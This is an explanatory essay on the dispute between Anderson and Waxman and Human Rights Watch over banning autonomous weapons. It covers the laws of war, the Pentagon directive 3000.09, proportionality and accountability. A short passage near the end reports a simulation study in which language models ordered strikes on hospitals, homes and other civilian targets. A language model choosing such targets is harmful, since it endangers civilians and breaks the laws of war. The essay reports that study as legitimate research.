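# Kenneth Anderson's dispute with Human Rights Watch over banning autonomous weapons

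## The 2012 report, its critics and the terms of the dispute

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School called on governments to ban, by treaty, weapons that choose and attack their own targets, though they acknowledged that no army yet had one. A week later, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied that such a ban would probably fail, and that if it succeeded, it might deprive civilians of the protection of weapons that make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They wanted governments to instead adapt the existing laws of war, also called international humanitarian law.

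### The parties

According to the acknowledgments in *Losing Humanity*, the 50-page Human Rights Watch report that opened the dispute, Bonnie Docherty researched and wrote it. She was a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch and a senior clinical instructor at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. Two of the clinic's law students, Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck, contributed to the research and writing. Foreign Policy lists Docherty, slightly less exactly, as a co-author. Steve Goose, the head of Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, edited the report, and Tom Malinowski, the organisation's Washington director, was one of three colleagues who reviewed it. Malinowski, rather than Docherty, later answered Anderson and Waxman in public.

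Anderson teaches at American University's Washington College of Law and has ties to the Hoover and Brookings policy institutes. Waxman teaches at Columbia and previously worked at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. They published their objections as *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique* (2012) on the national security law blog Lawfare. Both sides were friendly. Malinowski, who had known Waxman for years, began his answer by hoping that neither professor was "a cyborg sent from the future".

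### What the report asked for

Docherty argued that machines could not apply the rules that protect civilians, because those rules call for human judgment. She added that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing, that leaders with no troops at risk would go to war more readily, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing. For these reasons, Human Rights Watch and the clinic mainly recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. They also asked states to review "technologies and components that could lead to fully autonomous weapons" from the start of development, and asked roboticists to write a code of conduct for themselves.

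Much of the criticism concerned the word "development". Writing alone on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy in December 2012, Anderson pointed out that a ban enforced through reviews of components might reach well beyond weapons, because the report did not make clear whether the components had to come from a weapons programme.

The two sides largely agreed on timing. Human Rights Watch cited military and robotics experts who thought fully autonomous weapons possible within 20 to 30 years. Other estimates in the report were earlier (the British defence ministry thought autonomous swarms might be available in 2025), but many experts doubted that weapons would ever match human intelligence. Anderson and Waxman also expected the technology in "a few decades", and noted that it already existed in some very limited forms. They and Human Rights Watch disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Human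 Rights Watch wanted a ban before countries had invested too much to give the weapons up. Anderson and Waxman thought it unwise to settle by treaty, a generation in advance, what targeting machines would be able to do.

### In, on and out of the loop

Docherty sorted robotic weapons into three categories by the part a human plays in firing them. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry robot she describes, can illustrate all three. It detects people in the Demilitarized Zone by heat and movement and alerts a command centre, where a soldier decides whether to fire its machine gun and is therefore "in the loop". If the army set the robot to fire unless the soldier stopped it, he would be "on the loop". If it fired with nobody supervising, humans would be "out of the loop". An engineering journal had reported that the SGR-1 has an automatic mode in which it can make the decision to fire.

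Human Rights Watch defined a "fully autonomous weapon" as any out-of-the-loop weapon, or any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is too limited to matter. The report's examples of such supervision are an operator who has no time to override the computer and a single operator in charge of a swarm of dozens of aircraft. Operators of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, already had very little time to intervene. Peter Singer, a writer on military robots whom Docherty quotes, put the time for a veto at half a second. Human Rights Watch did not specify how much supervision is enough and left that to "further study".

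It also left room for a dispute over missile defence. Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor, worried that the ban would cover future versions of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets. Malinowski denied this in a reply that Wittes (2012) published with his own response in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. Malinowski wrote that Human Rights Watch had never argued for banning systems that fire on unmanned objects, and that its concern was machines that decide to kill people. Wittes answered by quoting the recommendation, which contains no exception for unmanned targets.

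Wittes had a point about the drafting, though he pressed it hard. Docherty had classed Iron Dome and similar systems as "automatic" rather than autonomous, because they run a set routine in a structured environment, and the recommendation refers to "lethal force". But she had also called them a step towards full autonomy. In an April 2013 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson reported that people at Human Rights Watch had told him they did not want the call for a ban read in extreme ways, and he advised them to put the limits in writing. That same month, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) placed automatic missile defences outside the ban and added in a note that a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons would not ban all autonomous robotics.

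### The legal terms

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. For example, a soldier may shoot a gunman on a roof but not the family in the room below.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attackers expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander who finds an enemy leader on a city street may have to call off the attack because a school bus has just turned the corner.

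A weapons review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but conducts such reviews anyway. Anderson and Waxman recall in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s.

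The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people caught up in war under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no specific rule applies. A lawyer could invoke it against a weapon that no treaty mentions and that strikes only soldiers, but in a way most people find abhorrent. Human Rights Watch invoked it against autonomous weapons, citing a survey by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours developing them, in which more than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life. The group conceded that such evidence does not make binding law.

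Much of the legal argument depends on the distinction between weapons that are unlawful in themselves, for instance because no one can aim them, and weapons that are unlawful only in certain uses. Anderson and Waxman put autonomous weapons in the second group. A system that cannot tell a fighter from a civilian might be illegal in a town but legal under the sea, where it meets only other machines. Human Rights Watch reasoned that because the rules are hard to follow, the whole class of weapons would fail to meet them.

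### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after the report came out, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the first public policy of any country on autonomous weapons. Both sides have since cited it in support of their positions, but they have described it very differently.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further help from its operator. This definition is broader than Human Rights Watch's. It includes a ship's gun that fires on its own while a sailor watches and can stop it, no matter how good the supervision is. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept the definition when it rewrote the directive.

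Three kinds of use can go through the ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human has selected, may apply lethal force.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, but may not select humans as targets.
- Other autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

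Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any other weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must make sure, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, that testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary may waive all of these conditions except the legal review.

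Malinowski told Lawfare's readers that the directive "prohibits, for now, the use of fully autonomous systems" for lethal and other kinetic operations. By January 2013, in a post published in Wittes's *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots* (2013), he was describing a rule against lethal force without a "man in the loop". "The Pentagon has just adopted such a rule," he wrote, and he proposed making it binding on other countries.

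The text does not support Malinowski's claim. It contains no prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "in the loop". Such a weapon can be approved, though three senior officials must sign off twice, which is a real hurdle. Malinowski could fairly have claimed that no lethal weapon of this kind would get through on routine approval, and that Pentagon officials were uneasy enough to require more.

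The April 2013 review is more careful. In it, Human Rights Watch calls the directive "in effect a moratorium" and describes both the senior approval and the deputy secretary's power of waiver, "a loophole within this loophole". But it still treats the approval procedure as an exception to a ban and finds in the directive a basic requirement for a human in the loop. In a news release the next day, Human Rights Watch (2013) said more bluntly that the Pentagon "for now" required a human in the loop for decisions about lethal force. Calling the directive a moratorium is at best a guess about how the three officials would use their power.

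Mark Gubrud, writing for a group of scientists and scholars that had also called for a ban, was less hopeful about the text. He thought that it looked at first glance like a "stony rejection" of the idea. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it as presuming that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines. Anderson read it much the same way and approved of it.

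The "for now" came from an expiry clause. The directive would lapse in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it within five years, and Human Rights Watch feared that officials would let the restraints go. Officials kept them, and the May 2017 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) has no expiry date. Another Human Rights Watch complaint still applies, because the directive does not specify whether one operator supervising a dozen on-the-loop weapons would count as an "appropriate" level of human judgment. Anderson admitted that readers could see "appropriate" as admirably flexible or as "just a weasel-word".

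### The order of the texts

Anderson and Waxman took their position before Human Rights Watch published its report. *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman 2012) already called prohibitory treaties "unworkable as well as ethically questionable" in a draft dated 5 April 2012. *Policy Review* printed the essay that December, so it can be mistaken for a response to the report. Its main subject was how the United States should review its own weapons and shape other countries' expectations. The two professors did not address the case for a ban directly until their Hoover Institution essay of April 2013, which was about twice as long, at some 12,000 words.

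In between, Wittes published a fiercer critique than theirs on 1 December 2012. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College followed with a legal rebuttal, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013). Docherty had quoted Schmitt on the difficulty of judging proportionality, and the two had disagreed in print in 2003 about the conduct of the Iraq war. In *Readings*, Anderson (2012) summarised Schmitt as finding that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a category, though particular systems could be.

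Human Rights Watch was meanwhile turning the report into a public campaign. In February 2013 it gathered signatures for a petition asking President Obama to stop "killer robots". Wittes asked Malinowski whether this was the serious conversation he had had in mind, and Malinowski admitted that the appeal was "clearly over-simplified". Wittes (2013) printed the full answer in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the international campaign in April, and Lawfare published Anderson and Waxman's response to it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

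| Date | Text | Whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 (draft), December 2012 (in print) | Anderson and Waxman, *Policy Review* essay | No one in particular |
| 19 November 2012 | Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, *Losing Humanity* | Addressed to states and roboticists |
| 26 November 2012 | Anderson and Waxman, critique on Lawfare | The report |
| 5 December 2012 | Malinowski's reply, posted by Anderson and Waxman | Anderson and Waxman, by name |
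| 14 January 2013 | Malinowski's further reply, posted by Wittes | Wittes, Anderson, Waxman and the commentator John Dehn, by name |
| April 2013 | Anderson and Waxman, Hoover essay | The case for a ban |
| April 2013 | Launch of the international campaign | Addressed to governments |
| 2014 and 2016 | Rebuttal papers by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic | "Critics" in general |

Of these replies, only Malinowski's two posts address Anderson and Waxman by name. He wrote them quickly, for a blog, before the Hoover essay existed. In their 2014 and 2016 papers, Human Rights Watch and the clinic take up the objections of "critics" one at a time and cite the two professors in the notes, alongside others who had made similar points.

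## Whether machines can and may make decisions to kill

Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war, and that it would be wrong to let them kill people even if they could. Tests and battlefield records could in theory settle the first objection, but not the second, at least for anyone who holds it as a matter of principle. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Anderson and Waxman suspected that many people who said machines would never be good enough really believed that no machine should kill, however good it was.

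### The toy guns and the enemy leader

To illustrate the problem of distinction, Human Rights Watch imagined a mother who runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier recognises a frightened parent and a game, and holds his fire. A machine might detect only a person running towards it and two others with weapons. Fighters in recent wars have often worn no uniform, so soldiers have had to identify them by their behaviour. Human Rights Watch argued that this requires judging their intentions. People read intentions partly by recognising emotions they have felt themselves. The group concluded that no technical fix could give a machine this ability.

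That conclusion is the weakest step in the argument. A doctor can recognise a heart attack without having had one, and a machine might likewise recognise fear without feeling it. The law also requires less insight into people's minds than the example suggests. In 2023 the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, pointed out that soldiers may attack a uniformed enemy whatever he is thinking, so the task is to recognise the uniform. But this point doesn't apply to the mother and her children, who are not in uniform.

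The second example, about proportionality, is an autonomous aircraft that correctly locates an enemy leader in a city. It must then keep track of everyone nearby as cars come and go and a school bus drives up, and weigh the civilians it expects to kill against the value of killing this leader. That value differs between leaders and changes during the war. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have expected, and Human Rights Watch thought no algorithm could reproduce such a judgment.

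Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose survey the group cited, had proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks an attack in two steps before the weapon fires. It first determines whether the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid the attack, and whether the weapon's orders require it. If the attack passes, the software estimates the chance of military success and the likely damage to civilians, then weighs one against the other. Arkin thought that robots with such a governor might behave better than soldiers, because they would have no fear, anger or instinct for self-preservation, but he said it was too early to know whether the design would work.

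The governor would not resolve either example by itself. It can block an attack on the woman only if another part of the machine has already classified her as a civilian, and it can weigh the leader's death only if someone has assigned it a numerical value.

Anderson and Waxman did not claim that engineers had solved these problems. They suggested starting with simple categories of lawful target, such as people who are shooting at the robot, and building up from there. They admitted that engineers were "a long way off" from programming proportionality for places full of civilians, but argued that armies did not have to begin with such places.

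### Weapons, uses and settings

Missile defence uses machines against machines, and attacks on submarines take place where there are few or no civilians. For harder settings, Anderson and Waxman proposed a fixed rule that the weapon may not fire, or must ask a human operator, if it detects any human within a set distance of the target. A machine with this rule would hold its fire in both of Human Rights Watch's examples. It would have to detect people, even inside a car or a house, but it would not have to decide who they were. However, an enemy could protect himself by standing next to someone.

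*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) gives the fullest account of the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses of weapons. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert. By the same reasoning, an army could lawfully send a machine that cannot recognise civilians against tanks in a remote desert, as long as its range or programming kept it there. Schmitt still considered an anti-personnel weapon built for use in towns unlawful in itself if it could not tell fighters from civilians.

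Schmitt, Anderson and Waxman have the stronger argument on this point, because Human Rights Watch judged a whole class of weapons by the places where they are hardest to use.

Human Rights Watch later gave a more practical reply in *Making the Case* (2016), observing that one can almost always imagine a lawful use for a condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, used to give the example of a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies then used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

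Not every weapon spreads in this way. Heller mentions the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range. It has stayed at sea because it only works in water. But in 2005 the US Army deployed the C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles, at its bases in Iraq. Human Rights Watch warned that shrapnel from such interceptions can hurt civilians in populated areas. The gun still did not fire at people, but it was no longer confined to the sea, where its use was easy to justify. A rule about distance from humans is also easier to abandon than a physical limit like the torpedo's, because the rule exists only in software.

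Human Rights Watch also replied that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon in the morning can only predict what it will find in the afternoon, yet the law requires each attack to be proportionate when it happens. Schmitt had suggested that commanders could set limits beforehand, such as a maximum level of civilian harm for an attack on a tank. They would keep the limit low and adjust it as the war changed, and the machine might raise it if it found many tanks together. Human Rights Watch answered that no programmer can foresee every situation. Schmitt thought that soldiers cannot either, and that the law requires only that both act reasonably.

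Much depends on how long the weapon operates on its own, and where. A commander can predict fairly well what will happen in an hour over empty sea, but can hardly do so for a week over a city.

### How sure is sure enough

Neither a soldier nor a machine can be certain about every target, so Anderson and Waxman argued that someone has to choose how confident each must be before firing, and that this threshold should vary with the mission. The law already sets a rough standard by requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt explains that the doubt must be enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and that an attacker may tolerate more of it in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

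For a machine, the standard has to be expressed as a number. Heller quotes an example in which the weapon fires if its camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent should prevent some mistaken attacks but let more real enemies go. A 95 per cent threshold keeps mistakes below one in twenty only if the probabilities the machine calculates match how often it is actually right. Testers would have to check this in the conditions where the army means to use the weapon.

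### Wittes's question

Lawfare's editor, Wittes (2012), argued in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* that banning the whole class of autonomous weapons would mean "preserving a minimum level of human error in targeting". He thought a ban was defensible only if one was certain that machines would always do worse than soldiers. He was willing to grant that no robot would ever understand the mother and her children, but asked why that should rule out an underwater weapon that hunts military submarines, or a robot that fires on uniformed soldiers advancing on American positions. To show what machines could already do, he posted a video of a factory robot sorting coloured pills without mistakes. Identifying insurgents is harder, because they try to pass as civilians. Wittes said he was agnostic about whether machines would do better than soldiers.

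Two famous disasters show that soldiers make mistakes, though not how often. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

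Suppose, for illustration, that in 1,000 engagements soldiers misidentify 50 targets and a machine misidentifies 20, and that every mistake leads to an unlawful attack. The machine would make 30 fewer unlawful attacks, a reduction of 60 per cent. If soldiers are the standard, this would answer the objection that machines cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones well enough. An army that refused to use the machine would be accepting 30 extra mistakes.

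The totals may hide large differences between settings, however. The same 1,000 engagements could break down like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Setting | Engagements | Soldiers' mistakes | Machine's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 900 | 40 | 2 |
| Towns | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

Here the machine makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but more in towns. The best policy is to use it only in open country, which reduces the total to 12. Schmitt argues that existing law already supports this policy, because attackers must choose the means that puts civilians at least risk when they can do so without losing military advantage. But if the army gets used to the machine and sends it everywhere, and half of the 1,000 engagements now take place in towns, the machine will make about 91 mistakes, compared with about 72 for soldiers. This illustrates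 the cluster-munitions objection, which a good overall average does not answer.

A machine with a lower error rate than soldiers can still make more mistakes if it fights more often. At 20 mistakes per 1,000 engagements, it reaches the soldiers' 50 mistakes after 2,500 engagements. This is a real concern because armies want these systems partly for their speed. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) describes operators who approve as many as 80 computer-suggested targets in an hour.

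The numbers don't measure proportionality. If the machine correctly identifies the enemy leader and kills everyone on the school bus beside him, it has made no mistake of identification. The numbers also don't settle who should be held responsible for the 20 wrongful attacks, or whether a machine should have carried out the other 980.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work offers little to replace the invented numbers. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) draws on software that already helps armies choose targets. Some of it locates people by their mobile phones, although data from phone masts cannot give a phone's exact position or show for certain who is carrying it. Other programs look for people who share characteristics with known targets. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that these are not autonomous weapons, because a human still decides, but argues that a weapon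 using the same data would have the same faults. The report gives good reason for caution by showing how machines can go wrong, but it does not show how often they do so compared with soldiers.

Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. They say that real systems are brittle and that engineers often train and test them on limited or artificial data. Heller's own examples give this criticism some support. One is a Chinese company's program that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do, but military targets, unlike consumer goods, may be camouflaged. Heller also reports that both sides in Ukraine have used drones capable of attacking on their own, but says it is unclear whether the drones have done so without human supervision. Their results therefore cannot simply be treated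 as evidence of how autonomous weapons perform.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, order strikes on hospitals, homes and other purely civilian targets in simulated wars. Because the simulation fixes in advance what each target is, this tests which targets a model chooses, not whether it can recognise a civilian through a camera. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that the promised precision of these weapons depends on sorting potential targets into categories, which is a point about design and gives no error rate.

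*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with members of the public at identifying aircraft with the help of an AI. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets showed automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine when it is wrong) less than half as often as the public. Trained supervisors may therefore catch more of a machine's errors than untrained ones, at least when they have a guide to check against.

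None of these works compares soldiers and autonomous weapons on the same task in the same battlefield conditions. Their evidence is too limited to show whether machines distinguish combatants from civilians better than soldiers do, and the answer may well differ between a desert and a town.

### Dignity and compassion

According to Anderson and Waxman, the sceptics believed that no weapon could ever pass an "ethical Turing test". In this imagined test, an observer tries to tell a human from a machine by their behaviour while both are hidden behind a veil. Anderson and Waxman accepted that machines might never pass, but saw no basis for ruling out the possibility that one could.

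People with a moral objection would still object to a machine that passed a test of legal compliance. Anderson and Waxman replied that whether the attacker is a human or a machine, which they called the "package", matters much less than whether it reliably behaves as the law requires. They expected that people who had come to trust driverless cars and robot surgeons would want the same technology in war if it proved safer. The comparison is imperfect because passengers and patients accept a machine's risks for their own benefit, while the person a weapon selects has accepted no risk, and the weapon is meant to kill him.

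Human Rights Watch based its objection on dignity. It argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to lose one, so letting it decide who dies fails to respect the person it kills. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch adds that such weapons reduce people to data points, and that this problem would remain even if the technology learned to assess targets properly. The objection covers soldiers as well as civilians, so it applies to one of Anderson and Waxman's easiest cases, an attack on a submarine, which may endanger no civilians but still kill the crew.

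Heller replies that the machine only carries out rules that people wrote, and that those people made the decision to kill. He also sees no more respect for the victim in older methods, because someone under a bomb dropped from 25,000 feet is just as faceless to the crew. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who fires into an area without knowing whom he will hit still understands what it is to kill a person, and that an autonomous weapon takes over his role without that understanding.

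Heller admits that he cannot refute an objection of pure principle, which people can only accept or reject. Anderson and Waxman had said much the same ten years earlier. But one can still ask how much harm is acceptable to uphold the principle. In the invented example, upholding it means 30 more mistaken attacks in every 1,000 engagements, which some critics would not accept. Heller quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes the weapons but concedes that there would be a strong case for using them if they killed fewer noncombatants.

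The argument from compassion is partly empirical. Human Rights Watch imagined a child pointing a gun at a soldier. The soldier could lawfully shoot, but unlike a robot, he might think of his own children and look for another way to respond. In 2016 it cited research on soldiers' reluctance to kill. It acknowledged that most of this research concerned enemy fighters, and assumed that soldiers would be more reluctant to kill bystanders.

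Schmitt pointed to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur as places where emotion had made people crueller. Anderson and Waxman also cited fear, panic and vengeance. They argued that human virtue in war is valuable because it protects people, and that a machine that protected them better would therefore be preferable. An army could also program its weapons never to shoot at a child, which is a stricter rule than the law imposes. But it could do this only for situations that someone had foreseen, and compassion is most useful in situations that no one foresaw. Compassion is also one reason soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

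### Conscience and opinion polls

The two sides also disagreed about whether the Martens Clause gives such moral unease legal force. Schmitt read the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law. Since treaties and custom now cover weapons so thoroughly, he thought it very unlikely that the clause alone would make a future weapon unlawful. Human Rights Watch replied that there is a gap, because no existing rule deals specifically with autonomous weapons. It cited the treaty that banned blinding laser weapons in advance, after campaigners and experts had invoked the clause. By the group's own account, however, governments agreed to that ban without agreeing that the lasers were already illegal. The precedent shows that an appeal to conscience can help persuade states to make a new rule, but not that the clause by itself forbids a weapon.

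Human Rights Watch cited two surveys as evidence of the public conscience. In a 2013 survey of Americans, 68 per cent of respondents who had a view opposed the move towards fully autonomous weapons, including 48 per cent who strongly opposed it. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 per cent were opposed. In 2015 an international survey of 1,002 people found that 56 per cent opposed developing and using the weapons. The most common reason, which 34 per cent of all respondents gave, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

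These results show that the unease extends beyond campaigners, and the military figure is striking. But the 68 per cent excludes everyone without a view, so opposition among all respondents was lower. The 1,002 people in the second survey came from 54 countries, an average of fewer than 19 per country, far too few to measure opinion in any one of them. In its discussion of the surveys, Human Rights Watch does not explain how the pollsters found their respondents. We also cannot tell from the percentages how many opponents would change their minds about a weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

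## Who answers for unlawful killings, and what restrains leaders

Suppose an army sends a fully autonomous aircraft to attack fighters gathering outside a town. The aircraft classifies mourners at a funeral as fighters and kills thirty of them. The commander wanted to hit fighters, the programmers tested their software in good faith, and the manufacturer built what the army had ordered. Human Rights Watch argued that the law has no fair and effective way to hold anyone responsible for such an attack, a problem known as the accountability gap.

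*Losing Humanity* covers the argument in a short chapter. Human Rights Watch made it in full in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Docherty wrote with students from the Harvard clinic.

### The commander

A crime consists of an act and a state of mind. Attacking civilians is the act in a war crime, but the commander in this example did not intend to attack any. A court could convict him as a direct perpetrator only if he had sent the aircraft out intending to commit a crime.

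Prosecutors can also use the doctrine of command responsibility, which covers officers who let their subordinates commit crimes. They must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch treated the aircraft as the subordinate and found that the doctrine hardly applied. A machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit the underlying crime, and no one can punish it. The commander could prevent the attack only if he foresaw it and could still call the aircraft off. He might not have time, or he might lose contact with the aircraft while it kept operating.

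The "should have known" standard is also narrower than it sounds. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that a commander had received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Merely neglecting to look for such information was not enough to convict him. If the same aircraft had attacked a wedding a month earlier, that would probably have been sufficient warning. It is less clear whether an attack by another aircraft running the same software would have been. Human Rights Watch feared that a weapon could kill unlawfully several times before anyone had a legal duty to stop it.

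In 2012 Human Rights Watch accepted that command responsibility would probably apply to a commander who knew of the danger and recklessly used the weapon. But by 2015 it held that the doctrine "would never be available", because a machine cannot commit a crime. The earlier view is more plausible. If the aircraft is a weapon and not a kind of soldier, a court can examine the commander's decision to use it and ignore the aircraft's state of mind. Human Rights Watch replied that the commander would still not have foreseen the killing. That is true of the commander in the example, but not of one who sends the same aircraft out unrepaired a week later. Even then, prosecutors would have to persuade the court that recklessness was enough for the crime they had charged.

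Human Rights Watch also compared the machine with a soldier, who can go to prison for his own crimes even if his commander knew nothing about them. But a soldier who shot the mourners honestly believing they were fighters would lack criminal intent too. So when nobody meant to kill civilians, replacing the soldier with a machine removes less criminal accountability than the comparison suggests. It does remove a person whom investigators could question and the army could discipline for carelessness.

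### The programmer, the manufacturer and the machine

The programmers did not intend the deaths either, and they knew less than the commander about where the aircraft would fly. There may be dozens of them, and they and the operators could blame one another. *Losing Humanity* cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that punishing programmers would be fair only if they had been negligent. Anderson and Waxman were more hopeful about the evidence, because programmers have to write down value judgments that a soldier makes in his head, and investigators could read them in the code. But Human Rights Watch expected governments to keep the code secret.

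Nobody in the dispute proposed prosecuting the weapon itself. International criminal courts try only people, and reprogramming a machine would do little to satisfy the families of those it had killed.

The families could sue for damages instead, since civil courts can act on negligence as well as intent. Human Rights Watch examined this option mainly under American law, because American courts are reputed to be friendly to plaintiffs. Many families would never reach a court, because war victims are often poor and displaced, and they would need lawyers and technical experts in a foreign country. Even if they did, the US government is immune from suits over policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapons, and from suits over combat or over harm that occurs abroad. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, American courts barred the victims'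 heirs from suing the government because the ship had been engaged in combat. The manufacturer of its air-defence system was immune for the same reason.

Manufacturers have another defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company hid no danger it knew about. Without that defence, the families would still have to prove a defect. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but it cannot infer from a civilian's death that a weapon malfunctioned, because even a proportionate attack may kill civilians. To prove that the design was defective, the families would normally point to a safer alternative, and a new kind of weapon may not have one.

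Most of these obstacles have little to do with autonomy. Sailors decided to fire on the airliner, and the victims' heirs still could not sue. Autonomy makes a defect harder to prove, but the immunities also protect governments and manufacturers when people fire the weapons. The half of *Mind the Gap* on civil liability is therefore better evidence that victims of war generally lack remedies than that autonomous weapons would take remedies away.

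A government could also compensate families without asking who was at fault, as some schemes do for people injured by vaccines. Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would agree to this. It added that payment alone assigns no blame, deters little and does not recognise that the dead were wronged.

### The responsibility of states

In their first reply, Anderson and Waxman called individual criminal liability important but "just one of many mechanisms" for enforcing the laws of war. In their Hoover essay, they wrote that courts could still punish people for grossly improper decisions about design or deployment. But they argued that the law protects civilians most when it binds a whole side in a war, by shaping how that side plans operations, writes its rules of engagement and reviews its weapons. In the funeral example, a legal review might have kept the aircraft away from towns.

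They concluded that it would be unfortunate to give up real reductions in harm to satisfy "an a priori principle that there always be a human to hold accountable". When Human Rights Watch quoted this sentence in 2016, it cut the proviso "assuming there are any such gains", which matters because the gains are still unproven.

Human Rights Watch answered that accountability is more than an a priori principle, because punishment deters future crimes, gives victims some satisfaction, and is required by law. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and human rights law gives victims a right to an effective remedy. The duty to prosecute does not help much in the funeral example, because nobody attacked the mourners deliberately. The right to a remedy is more useful, since it also covers violations that are not crimes.

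Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* accepts that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon, and that this might change the state's conduct, but it limits its analysis to individuals and companies. One reason it gives is that punishing particular offenders keeps victims from blaming a whole people, which can lead to revenge. It also points out that sovereign immunity protects governments from victims' suits. These are good reasons to want trials as well as state responsibility, but they don't answer Anderson and Waxman's claim that planning and legal review prevent more deaths than trials do.

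Anderson and Waxman do not show how the families would get a remedy. Their examples of collective responsibility all concern what an army does before or during an operation. They name no court, fund or procedure to which a mourner's widow could turn afterwards. States do sometimes pay. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran brought at the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and agreed to compensate the families of the Iranian victims. But this took more than seven years, and it depended on a government willing to bring the case.

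The two approaches are compatible, since a state could pay the families automatically and also prosecute any commander who used the weapon recklessly. In 2016, Human Rights Watch suggested another solution, a treaty that would ban the weapons and require states to hold anyone who broke the ban responsible for what the weapon did. Prosecutors could then focus on the decision to use a forbidden weapon, which is easier to prove than an intention to kill mourners. States could apply a similar rule to weapons they permit only in certain places, and punish commanders who use them elsewhere.

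### Leaders whose soldiers are safe

Human Rights Watch also worried that autonomous weapons would weaken two restraints on leaders that, unlike courts, work before anyone is killed. One is the fear of losing soldiers. *Losing Humanity* argues that a government with no troops at risk would go to war more readily, and that civilians in the war zone would bear more of the danger. Its main evidence is the opinion of Peter Singer and other military experts that drones had already made it easier for leaders to choose force.

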